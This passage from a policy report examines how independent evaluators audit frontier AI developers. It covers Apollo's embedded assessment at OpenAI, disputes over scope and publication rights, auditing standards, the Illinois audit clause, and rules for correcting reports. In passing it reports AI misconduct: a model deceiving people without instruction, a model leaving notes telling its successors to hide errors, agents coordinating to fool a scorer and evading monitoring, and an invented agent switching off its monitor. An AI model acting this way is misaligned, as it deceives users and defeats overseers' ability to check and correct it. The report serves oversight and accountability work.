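AISI worked from its own records of its own test, which is the best kind of evidence. It had a reason to judge itself leniently, but it admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. It planned an independent review by METR and was still working out the scope when it published its report. The evidence so far strongly supports the conclusion that Mythos 5 can try to deceive real people in pursuit of a task without anyone instructing it to, but how often it would do so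 elsewhere is unknown.

### Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

Apollo agreed to send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. In slightly simpler words, they are:

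1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The first three claims are that something did not or does not happen, so Apollo will need much more evidence to support them than to refute them. The third also depends on how much OpenAI could see. METR and Redwood estimate that 6% to 25% of the relevant agent traffic in July was not eligible for monitoring. Unless OpenAI kept other records of that traffic, Apollo cannot tell whether it contained any subversion.

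There may already be evidence against the first claim for one model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, cites an earlier OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Whether this refutes the claim depends on what Apollo counts as subversion and on whether the training rewarded this behaviour.

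Apollo's planned access is much deeper than the access it had during its three days with Astra. It should be able to query checkpoints from different stages of training and examine relevant code, data and monitoring systems. It should also see results, including rewards and the available reasoning, from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with staff OpenAI authorises, although it can suggest people.

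Under the agreement, Apollo may publish information from discussions with those staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI attested to it or the training records showed it. If OpenAI declined and the records were outside the agreed scope, Apollo could report the refusal and its effect on the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

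Interviews are weak evidence, so it is reasonable for the rule to require the company to attest to a statement before Apollo publishes it. But OpenAI has more reason to attest to favourable statements than to unfavourable ones. Apollo could make this bias visible by publishing how many attestations it requested for each claim and how many OpenAI declined.

Employees may also be reluctant to speak. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers over their contacts with an outside researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and were not fired for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this. Either way, Mowshowitz is probably correct that the firings could discourage other staff from talking openly to evaluators, which would make interviews less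 useful even as leads.

Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each will cover Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under. Its head of research publicly criticised those conditions within three weeks of the announcement.

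### The December dispute over scope

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. He said the company had interpreted the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, adds that outside experts thought this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems follow their creators' aims.

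Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during negotiations. Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026) reports that another OpenAI employee said the "part" in question was a frontier model's full training run.

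Both descriptions could be accurate. Chen confirmed that he was talking about OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, measured by computing power. A run can be the largest a company has done and still be only one stage in training one model. If the other employee meant the model's whole training, the scope is wider than Chen's description suggests but still covers only one model.

Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, sided with Apollo in a memo, saying that the access was insufficient for what Apollo has to verify and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Transluce had also said at the start that its own access was not comparable to an employee's. In OpenAI's favour, neither side has publicly identified a specific access request that the company refused, and a pilot can reasonably begin with one important run. However, OpenAI has not said which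 part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate.

The dispute matters because of how the four claims are worded. One run might show that OpenAI's training did encourage subversion, but a clean result would support only a narrower claim, such as "this run did not encourage subversion". It would be little evidence of how other models behaved during internal use. OpenAI should therefore either widen the access or narrow the claims. If it does neither, Apollo would have to disclaim a conclusion on at least some of the claims, as Nightingale expects.

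By 5 December the two sides had not announced an agreement, and nobody had given a date for Apollo's final report. Four months from the announcement would be mid-March 2027, but the work could end later because Apollo had not said when the pilot would begin.

| Review | Time and people | Main evidence | Most important gaps | Strongest conclusion the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Six days on site, 29 July to 16 August; two people from METR and one from Redwood | 1.2 million message-board entries and about 1,300 transcripts | No access to the main model; some falsified records; OpenAI chose the dates | Hundreds of agents coordinated the attack, probably mainly to fool the scorer |
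| OpenAI's monitoring | 21 July to 11 August; one person each from METR and Redwood | Internal code, documents and discussions with staff | Public summary only; reviewers had not verified the fixes | In July, agents could in principle have avoided monitoring |
| AISI's cyber test | 25 to 28 July for the incident, about a week to publication; AISI's own staff | AISI's records of all 122 runs | Unusual conditions, linked runs and no completed outside review in AISI's account | Mythos 5 can try to deceive real people without instructions to do so |
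| Subversion at OpenAI | Four months, agreed in November; six people from Apollo | Planned access to checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems and authorised staff | Disputed scope; OpenAI decides whether to attest to what staff say | None yet |

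## Who signs a report and who controls its text

Apollo will write its own reports on its work at OpenAI, but it can include some of what OpenAI's staff tell it only if OpenAI attests to that information. Readers can therefore learn little from the name on a report about who controlled its contents. Sign-off covers four decisions that different people should make.

Someone has to accept the evidence by judging that the tests and records are sound and sufficient. Someone has to approve the conclusion by judging that its wording follows from the evidence. Someone has to authorise the release and set its date, and someone has to clear confidential material by deciding what readers may not see.

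| Decision | Who should make it | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the evidence | The lead evaluator, who knows how the tests worked | A manager accepts runs from a faulty harness because the score looks plausible |
| Approving the conclusion | The lead evaluator, with the agreement of a reviewer from outside the team | The people who built the test defend its result |
| Authorising release | The evaluator's director or board | The developer delays an unfavourable report until after the launch |
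| Clearing confidential material | The developer's security or legal staff, on grounds agreed beforehand, with the evaluator free to dispute their choices | Staff working on the launch call an embarrassing result a trade secret |

Developers need a say in redactions because an evaluator may not know that a harmless-looking number would help a competitor copy a training method. But a developer that both clears the text and authorises its release can block a report by delaying the redactions, without disputing anything in it.

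A small evaluator may have too few people to separate all four decisions. It should at least have someone outside the team check the conclusion, and it should never let the developer approve the conclusion.

### The engagement quality review

Accountants call this outside check an engagement quality review. American auditors of public companies follow the PCAOB's AS 1220, and many firms elsewhere follow ISQM 2, from the IAASB. The two standards differ in detail, but the review broadly goes like this:

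1. The firm appoints a reviewer who has the skill to judge the work, is independent of the client and takes no part in the audit. Someone who recently led the same audit must normally wait two years.
2. The reviewer studies the plan, including what the team considers the main risks and how large an error would matter.
3. The reviewer discusses the team's most important judgments with the lead auditor and reads the records behind them. This is not a second audit, and the lead auditor remains responsible for the first.
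4. The reviewer checks how the team dealt with errors it found, whether it sought advice on contentious questions and whether the firm is independent.
5. The reviewer reads the draft report beside the company's own statements.
6. The reviewer either agrees to the release or objects.

Under AS 1220, a reviewer may not approve a report if they know of a significant deficiency, which means that the team lacks sufficient appropriate evidence, has reached the wrong overall conclusion or has written an unsuitable report, or that its firm isn't independent. The client may not use the report until the reviewer approves it. Under ISQM 2, the lead auditor may not date the report until the reviewer has finished. If the two cannot settle an objection, the reviewer takes it to someone else in the firm.

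An AI evaluator's reviewer would also focus on the judgments that could change the conclusion. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the obvious one was how to score cheating, and reviewing that for an hour would have been more useful than rechecking easy tasks for a day.

Neither standard binds AI evaluators. Even an accounting firm that checked a developer's safeguards under ISAE 3000 would not automatically need this review. The IAASB requires it mainly for audits of listed companies, and for other work only when the law requires it or the firm decides the risks call for it.

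Finding reviewers may be harder than following the steps, because few people have the necessary skills. Both standards allow a reviewer from outside the firm, so AI evaluators could review each other's work. The contract with the developer would have to give that reviewer access from the start.

### Records and signatures

AS 1215, the PCAOB's documentation standard, requires records that an experienced outsider can follow, as ISAE 3000 does. The records must also show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it and when, and must include any important information that contradicts the final conclusion.

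Auditors must finish the necessary work and obtain sufficient evidence before they release the report. The PCAOB has cut the time they then have to assemble the file from 45 days to 14, and they must keep the file for seven years. After the assembly deadline, they may add documents if they record a date, a name and a reason, but they may not remove any. If the file later suggests that someone skipped a procedure, the auditor needs persuasive evidence that it was done, and an oral explanation alone is not enough.

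These rules exist partly because a signature proves little. It shows that the named person, or someone with their password, signed the document, but not whether the reviewer spent two days on the evidence or opened the file for two minutes.

A record of what the reviewer did is better proof. Under AS 1220, the file must identify the documents the reviewer read and the date the reviewer agreed to the release. The file is more convincing if it also contains the reviewer's questions, the team's answers and any wording that changed as a result. A careful review may find nothing to change, but the reviewer should still be able to list what they read and explain why the hardest judgment was reasonable. An evaluator could also test its reviewers as researchers test AI auditors, by planting a serious error in a practice file and seeing who finds it.

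AI tools make signatures harder to interpret. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, three people could not read all of the more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' board, so AI agents did much of the analysis. A person who signs such a report can vouch for the method and the records they checked. The file should therefore separate the records people read from those only a model processed.

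### What a ten-day audit can shorten

Most of the delay in a review comes from waiting, and an evaluator can remove much of it by preparing before the developer grants access.

| Step | What can be shorter | What has to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the terms | A standard contract, signed before day 1, with the permitted grounds for redaction | A clause giving the evaluator control of the conclusion |
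| Finding a reviewer | A list of qualified people who have already signed confidentiality agreements | The reviewer's independence from the team and the developer |
| Reviewing the work | Reading only what bears on the main judgments, from day 2 onwards | Some raw evidence that the reviewer chooses |
| Settling objections | A call, with the answer recorded in a sentence or two | A satisfactory answer to every serious objection before release |
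| Clearing confidential material | A two-day limit for the developer | Time for the evaluator to describe or dispute each redaction |
| Assembling the file | Finishing after release | Collecting the evidence before release |

Suppose an audit has eight important judgments and the reviewer spends 90 minutes on each. With two hours for the plan and two for the final report, the review takes 16 hours, or two working days spread over the ten. The reviewer should spend part of that time reading raw transcripts. If an automatic scorer has marked 10% of them wrongly, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.9^20). Reading all 20 at ten minutes each takes a little over three hours.

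Leaving the whole review until day 9 would save no time, because the reviewer might then find a fault that the team could have fixed on day 3. If a serious objection remains on day 10, the evaluator can either weaken the conclusion until the reviewer agrees or miss the deadline. If the evaluator published before the review was finished, the reviewer would be looking for reasons to recall the report instead of checking it before release.

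### The Illinois audit clause

Illinois has written some of these decisions into law. Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. A developer qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

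The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10. Among other things, the developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, report on its models and avoid materially false or misleading statements about that risk. The framework must cover ten topics, but the developer writes it and sets its own danger thresholds. A favourable audit would therefore mean that the developer kept its promises, which could be weak.

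An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could presumably qualify by hiring such experts. The work must be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but the Act doesn't name any. It also doesn't explicitly require an engagement quality review.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

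The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published under the Act. To protect secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, keep information confidential and accept limits on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials. Strict limits could leave the auditor without a file to use in defending the report years later. To address this, the developer could store the file while the auditor keeps a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would reveal any later change.

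The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior staff to implement them and given those staff enough authority;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit;
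- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have;
- the methods and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

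The auditor accepts the evidence and approves the conclusion, while the developer releases and redacts the report. The 30-day limit removes much of the danger in letting the developer control the release, but redaction has weaker safeguards. The developer may not redact text because it is embarrassing, but the Act gives the auditor no explicit right to challenge a redaction in public, and the developer's confidentiality terms might forbid it. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact that copy too. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain them sometimes.

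### Payment and independence

A ban on payment by results still leaves an auditor with a reason to please the client. Suppose an annual audit earns $1 million, and an unfavourable report makes the developer 30 percentage points more likely to choose someone else next year. The report would then reduce the auditor's expected fees for that year by $300,000. The Illinois Act lets the developer choose its auditor and doesn't set a minimum term. Appointing auditors for several years and allowing dismissal only for stated reasons would weaken this incentive.

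Evaluators that refuse payment from developers avoid part of the problem. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so losing a developer's goodwill would harm it less than it would harm a firm that depends on fees. But METR's most valuable work requires access, which developers can refuse to renew. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

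METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships with companies affected how it designed the process and how readily it contested redactions. It sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims. It also offered participants a "silent exit option". If companies with worse results are more likely to use such an option, those left in the published report will look better than the group that started.

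### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed. Reuters relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks, but it had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

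Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

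A developer can change a report's text without such a right of approval, as happened with the report on the Hugging Face attack. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. The public version also omits some quantities and part of one agent's name. METR and Redwood then edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

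Many of these edits may have improved the report, but readers can't tell a correction from a softened criticism because they haven't seen the earlier draft. Paraphrases carry a similar but smaller risk, since readers get METR's interpretation of the agents' words instead of the words themselves. METR could have resolved most of these doubts by publishing a list of the changes OpenAI requested, with its reason for accepting each.

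Evaluators had already set out their own terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter of 18 September, which more than 200 researchers had signed by the time of Reuters' account. They include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and the heads of several evaluation groups. The signatories want companies to accept five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. No AI company owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with the company, and their pay never depends on their findings.
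2. Companies admit several evaluation groups with different expertise and let them disclose where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can speak to the company's board promptly and without filtering, and can publish their findings and evidence. Redactions protect only critical interests, such as security and intellectual property, and apply for a limited time.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such conclusions.
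5. Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who assess similar risks, including private conversations with employees.

Some signatories would gain work or influence if companies agreed to their terms. That is a reason to examine the terms, but most resemble what accountants already expect. The condition on auditors' other business may be the hardest to meet, because the large consultancies that could supply many auditors may also sell AI services or advise the developers.

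On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had office space, company hardware and access roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. They still could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may publicly challenge. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

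SecureBio is in the lowest tier, although its rules don't let developers remove unfavourable findings. Those rules are compatible with Anthropic's right of approval only if Anthropic never refuses approval because of what SecureBio found. SecureBio had already published one pilot review for Anthropic, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more rights after the next one. But if a developer did block a report in this tier, the public might never learn that the report existed.

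### Confidentiality and independence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for confidentiality on the grounds that some safety information would help malicious actors and that details of the company's computing and training are commercially sensitive. The company therefore lets evaluators see this information and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Without confidentiality, developers would probably share much less, and the public would learn less.

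Evaluators can also leak information. According to Reuters' sources, companies said they worried about evaluators taking secrets to rivals, and discussed having staff watch them work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear has some basis, since attackers stole an access key for public models from METR in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But an observer would make employees less candid, and a ban on working for two companies at once would shrink the already small pool of reviewers.

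The evaluators argue that if a developer picks the evaluator, grants access and approves the text, outsiders who rely on the report have little more reason to trust it than to trust the developer. Developers preparing to sell shares to the public also have a financial motive to suppress bad news, and they can cite confidentiality as a respectable reason for doing so.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of a report. Secrecy can justify withholding a training method or a working attack, but it rarely justifies control over the conclusion, because an evaluator can usually state the conclusion without revealing the secret. For example, METR could tell the public that an OpenAI agent might have hidden hundreds of its actions from monitoring, without publishing instructions for hiding them.

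### Redacting secrets but not bad news

The natural compromise is to let developers redact secrets but not unfavourable findings, as SecureBio's rules do. This rule seems workable for top-level conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and published its verdict in May: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other things, METR criticised the sample size and framing of Anthropic's staff survey.

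The rule does less to protect the evidence. In November 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic arguably kept to the rule, but much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

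Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument, but outsiders can't test it without seeing what Anthropic removed. METR's table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss partly remedies this, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

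A developer can also publish a finding without its uncertainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two but said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. If this account is right, the public statement matched the central estimate but omitted how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it. Disclosing that uncertainty seems unlikely to have revealed a trade secret.

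Redactions that are individually justified can still mislead as a group. Suppose a report contains ten favourable pieces of evidence and ten unfavourable ones, and six on each side contain secrets that justify redaction. If the developer redacts all six of the unfavourable pieces but only one of the favourable ones, readers see nine favourable pieces and four unfavourable ones. Evidence that was evenly balanced now looks 69% favourable.

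A better rule would require the evaluator to settle its conclusion, level of confidence and limitations before the developer sees a draft, and then to publish a list of any changes the developer persuades it to make. The developer should give a reason for each redaction. The evaluator should state which conclusions depend on redacted evidence and, where this would not reveal a secret, how many redactions removed favourable material and how many removed unfavourable material. Each redaction should have an end date, as the open letter's signatories propose, unless the information would still be dangerous.

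Someone independent of both sides, such as a regulator or a second evaluator, should also read the full version and report whether the redactions fit the agreed grounds. Adding a reader increases the risk of a leak, so the developer could reasonably insist that the reading take place on its premises. Checking the redactions in a finished report should take days at most, and the reader could do it after publication if the launch cannot wait. None of this would stop an evaluator from leaving criticism out of the full version for fear of losing access.

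## When to correct, withdraw or retire a report

Even an evaluator with full control over its text will sometimes publish a mistake, and the right response depends on how the mistake affects the report's conclusion. The evaluator can correct the report and keep it in force, or withdraw it by stating publicly that it no longer stands. It can also issue a non-reliance notice to tell readers to stop using all or part of the report, sometimes before anyone has established the facts.

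Take the invented audit in which a coding agent left its monitoring software alone in all 300 runs. It could run into four kinds of trouble:

| Situation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The report gives the wrong end date for the tests | Correct the text and record the change |
| Unsupported conclusion | Part of the test did not work, though the agent may still be safe | Get the missing evidence, or tell readers to stop relying on the claim |
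| False conclusion | The agent switched off the monitor in 3% of runs, and the scorer missed it | Withdraw the claim and publish the right figure |
| Expired report | The developer has since replaced the agent | Mark the report as expired and test the new version |

An error is a slip only if it changes no conclusion and no reader would reasonably have acted differently without it. The size of the error is a poor guide to whether it is a slip. If an evaluator prints 0.9% instead of 1.1%, the difference is tiny, but a customer whose limit is 1% might have decided differently with the correct figure.

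Unsupported conclusions are common even in a mature profession. The PCAOB (2024) reported that in about 40% of the public-company audits its inspectors reviewed in 2022, the auditor had not obtained sufficient appropriate evidence for the opinion, up from about 34% in 2021 and 29% in 2020. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the share across all audits is probably lower. Many of the unsupported opinions may still have been correct.

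To tell a false conclusion from an expired one, the evaluator has to work out when the relevant fact became true. If a jailbreak invented in October also works on the version tested in June, the weakness already existed in June. The claim "the safeguards resist determined attackers" was therefore false from the start, though "the safeguards resisted the 50 attacks we tried" is still true. If the developer weakened the safeguards in October, the June report was correct when written but has since expired.

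Evaluators should sort each conclusion separately, since one broken test may leave the rest of a report intact.

### New facts about the client

The most detailed procedure is in the PCAOB's *AS 2905*. It applies when auditors of financial statements learn of facts that existed on the date of their report and might have changed it. Auditors have no general duty to go looking for such facts. But if they receive information that they would have investigated during the audit, they should take these steps:

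1. **Check the facts.** The auditor finds out, as soon as practicable, whether the information is reliable and whether the facts existed on the date of the report. The auditor also asks the client to cooperate.
2. **Decide whether they matter.** The auditor goes further only if the facts would have affected the report and if people who rely on it, or are likely to, would consider them important. The time since publication is relevant here.
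3. **Have the client tell users.** If the auditor can quickly determine the effect, the client issues revised statements with a revised audit report. If the next period's report is imminent, the revision can go there. If the investigation will be long and a revision looks necessary, the client tells users not to rely on the statements or the report, and that new versions will follow.
4. **Confirm that the client has done so.**
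5. **Act alone if the client refuses.** The auditor tells every board member about the refusal and what will happen next. Unless a lawyer advises otherwise, the auditor then tells the client to stop associating the report with the statements, and tells regulators and all known users to stop relying on it.
6. **Keep to the facts.** The auditor describes the information and its effect on the report, without unnecessary detail or comments on anyone's conduct or motives. If the client's lack of cooperation prevented a proper investigation, the auditor can say so without giving the details, but only if the auditor believes that the statements are likely to be misleading.

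The PCAOB's *AI 22*, an official interpretation of the standard, confirms that an auditor's duty to check the facts continues even if the auditor resigns or is fired. AI evaluators need a similar rule because their contracts may end soon after a launch.

Most of this procedure would suit AI evaluations. An AI developer publishes the system card that most people read, so it should correct the card, just as an audited company corrects its financial statements. But an evaluator that publishes its own report can correct it without waiting for the developer.

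Putting the revision in the next report is less suitable for AI evaluations, because the next report will often cover a different model and have different readers. The PCAOB accepts that auditors usually cannot contact individual investors, and that notifying a regulator is then often the only practicable option. AI evaluators may have no regulator to notify, in which case they have to rely more on a public notice.

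### Gaps in the auditor's own work

Sometimes the auditor realises that the audit left something out, without having learned anything new about the client. The PCAOB has a separate standard for this situation and is replacing it.

The old version of the PCAOB's *AS 2901*, from 1983, requires auditors who realise that they omitted a necessary procedure to consider whether they can still support their opinion. Other tests, or a later audit, may have made up for the omission. If they cannot support it, and they believe that people are relying on the report, they should promptly carry out the procedure or an alternative. If that is impossible, they should consult a lawyer about what to do.

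The new version of the PCAOB's *AS 2901* is stricter. An auditor who lacked sufficient appropriate evidence should obtain it or, if that is not possible, follow steps 3 to 6 above to prevent future reliance on the report. The response to lesser deficiencies depends on their nature and severity.

The new version also covers cases where the auditor is unsure whether anyone still relies on the report. It applies unless it is probable that nobody does, whereas the old version required the auditor to act only if they believed people were relying on the report or were likely to. The PCAOB normally counts it as evidence of reliance if the company's latest filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to include the audit report. The closest equivalent for AI would be an evaluation that a developer quotes in a current system card.

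The new version is still due to take effect on 15 December 2026. The PCAOB had chosen 15 December 2025 but postponed it by a year, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. In its *Supplemental Request for Comment* (June 2026), the PCAOB decided against a further delay because it thought firms had had ample time to prepare. In September it amended QC 1000, a related standard on firms' quality control, but kept the date. The SEC approved those amendments on 2 November, according to Bramwell's *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (2026). The PCAOB's *All Oversight Updates* (2026) lists no further postponement up to 10 November.

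Under QC 1000, as amended in September, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit must consider whether similar deficiencies exist in its other audits (PCAOB, 2026). This applies only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. AI evaluators have even more reason to check, because they may use the same harness for every developer they test.

Under the 2018 edition of the Yellow Book, if US government auditors discover after releasing a performance audit report that they lacked sufficient, appropriate evidence, they should tell the audited organisation, whoever arranged the audit and other known users not to rely on the unsupported findings. They should tell them in the same way they distributed the report. If the report is on their public website, they should remove it and post a notice saying so. They then decide whether to do more work,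 and either reissue the report with revised findings or repost the original if nothing has changed.

According to GAO's *Chapter 9*, the 2024 edition still has a rule on this subject. The steps and the rules on evidence both appear to have carried over.

The PCAOB and GAO differ mainly over whether to warn readers before doing more work. Under the new AS 2901, an auditor can fill the gap first and, if the opinion holds up, has no explicit duty to tell readers about it. GAO's auditors warn users before deciding whether to do more work. The PCAOB's approach avoids alarming people about a problem that one more test might solve, while GAO's protects anyone who has to make a decision in the meantime. An AI evaluator that can rerun its tests overnight could reasonably repair the report first, but one that has to negotiate for access should warn readers before negotiating.

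### The invented audit loses 120 runs

In the invented audit, the evaluator reported that the agent switched off its monitor in fewer than 1% of runs. Three weeks after publication, an engineer reuses the harness for another client and notices that in one configuration the agent never had permission to stop the monitor. The engineer confirms this with a control test in which the agent is ordered to switch off the monitor, tries, and fails. The engineer then checks the logs and finds that 120 of the 300 runs used this configuration. Those runs are void because the agent could not have switched off the monitor in them.

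The other 180 runs are valid and clean. The formula for a test with no failures gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/180) = 1.65%

The 180 clean runs support an upper bound of only about 1.7%. If the true rate were 1%, 180 runs would all come out clean about 16% of the time, compared with about 5% for 300 runs. The published claim is now unsupported, but nobody has shown it to be false.

The evaluator should also check which scenarios it lost by discarding the faulty runs. If the faulty configuration included every scenario in which the agent worked overnight without supervision, the remaining runs provide no direct evidence about such work, and the evaluator would have to narrow the claim as well as change the number.

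Suppose a bank uses only agents whose upper bound is below 1%, while a hospital accepts any agent below 5%. A correction that moves an agent's upper bound across 1% but leaves it below 5% would change the bank's decision but not the hospital's. The evaluator does not know either limit, so it has to tell both about the correction.

Repeating the 120 runs would take one night. But the developer needs a week to restore access to the version the evaluator tested, which is too long to leave the bank uninformed. The evaluator therefore publishes a notice:

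> We no longer stand by our finding that this agent switches off its monitor in fewer than 1% of runs. In 120 of our 300 runs, a fault in our software made it impossible for the agent to do this. The other 180 runs were unaffected and support an upper limit of about 1.7%. We have not seen the agent switch off its monitor in any run. We expect to publish new results by 14 July. The fault does not affect our other findings.

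Before testing resumes, the evaluator commits to exactly 120 new runs and to counting all of them. Otherwise it could keep testing until it got a clean set. The new runs join the 180 valid ones, so the total is again 300:

| Failures in the 120 new runs | 95% upper bound from all 300 | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | Reissue the report with the original claim and an account of the fault |
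| 1 to 6 | 1.6% to 3.9% | Reissue with the higher bound and describe the failures first |
| 7 or more | 4.3% or more | Withdraw the claim as false and publish the new results |

The cutoff is seven failures in 300 runs because, at a true failure rate of 1%, seven or more would occur only about 3% of the time. Six or more would occur about 8% of the time, so six failures would be weaker evidence against the claim.

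If there were a single failure, the upper bound would be about 1.57%, slightly lower than the 1.65% from the 180 clean runs, because the evaluator would have more data. But the failure would also show that the agent can switch off its monitor, which nobody had seen before. That finding matters more than a small improvement in the bound, so it belongs at the top of the new report.

If the developer refuses access or has deleted the tested version, the evaluator cannot repeat the runs. Testing a newer version would provide evidence mainly about that version. The evaluator should permanently withdraw the 1% claim, reissue the report with the 1.7% bound and explain why it could not repeat the runs.

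If the logs did not show which runs used the faulty configuration, the evaluator would have to withdraw the whole result, because even if it knew that about 120 runs were void, it could not tell which scenarios it had actually tested. Good records can allow an evaluator to correct a finding instead of withdrawing it.

### When a sound report expires

The PCAOB's procedures for later discoveries cover only facts that existed on the date of the report and gaps in the work behind it, so they do not cover expiry. This makes sense for financial statements, which describe a past date or period. Borrowing money in 2026 does not make a company's 2025 balance sheet wrong. But readers of an AI evaluation usually want to know about the system they are using now.

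An evaluator should state in the report what would cause it to expire. The obvious conditions are a new version of the model (even under the same name), a change to its filters or instructions, and new tools or permissions. For example, an agent that gains access to a company's email can do things the evaluator never tested.

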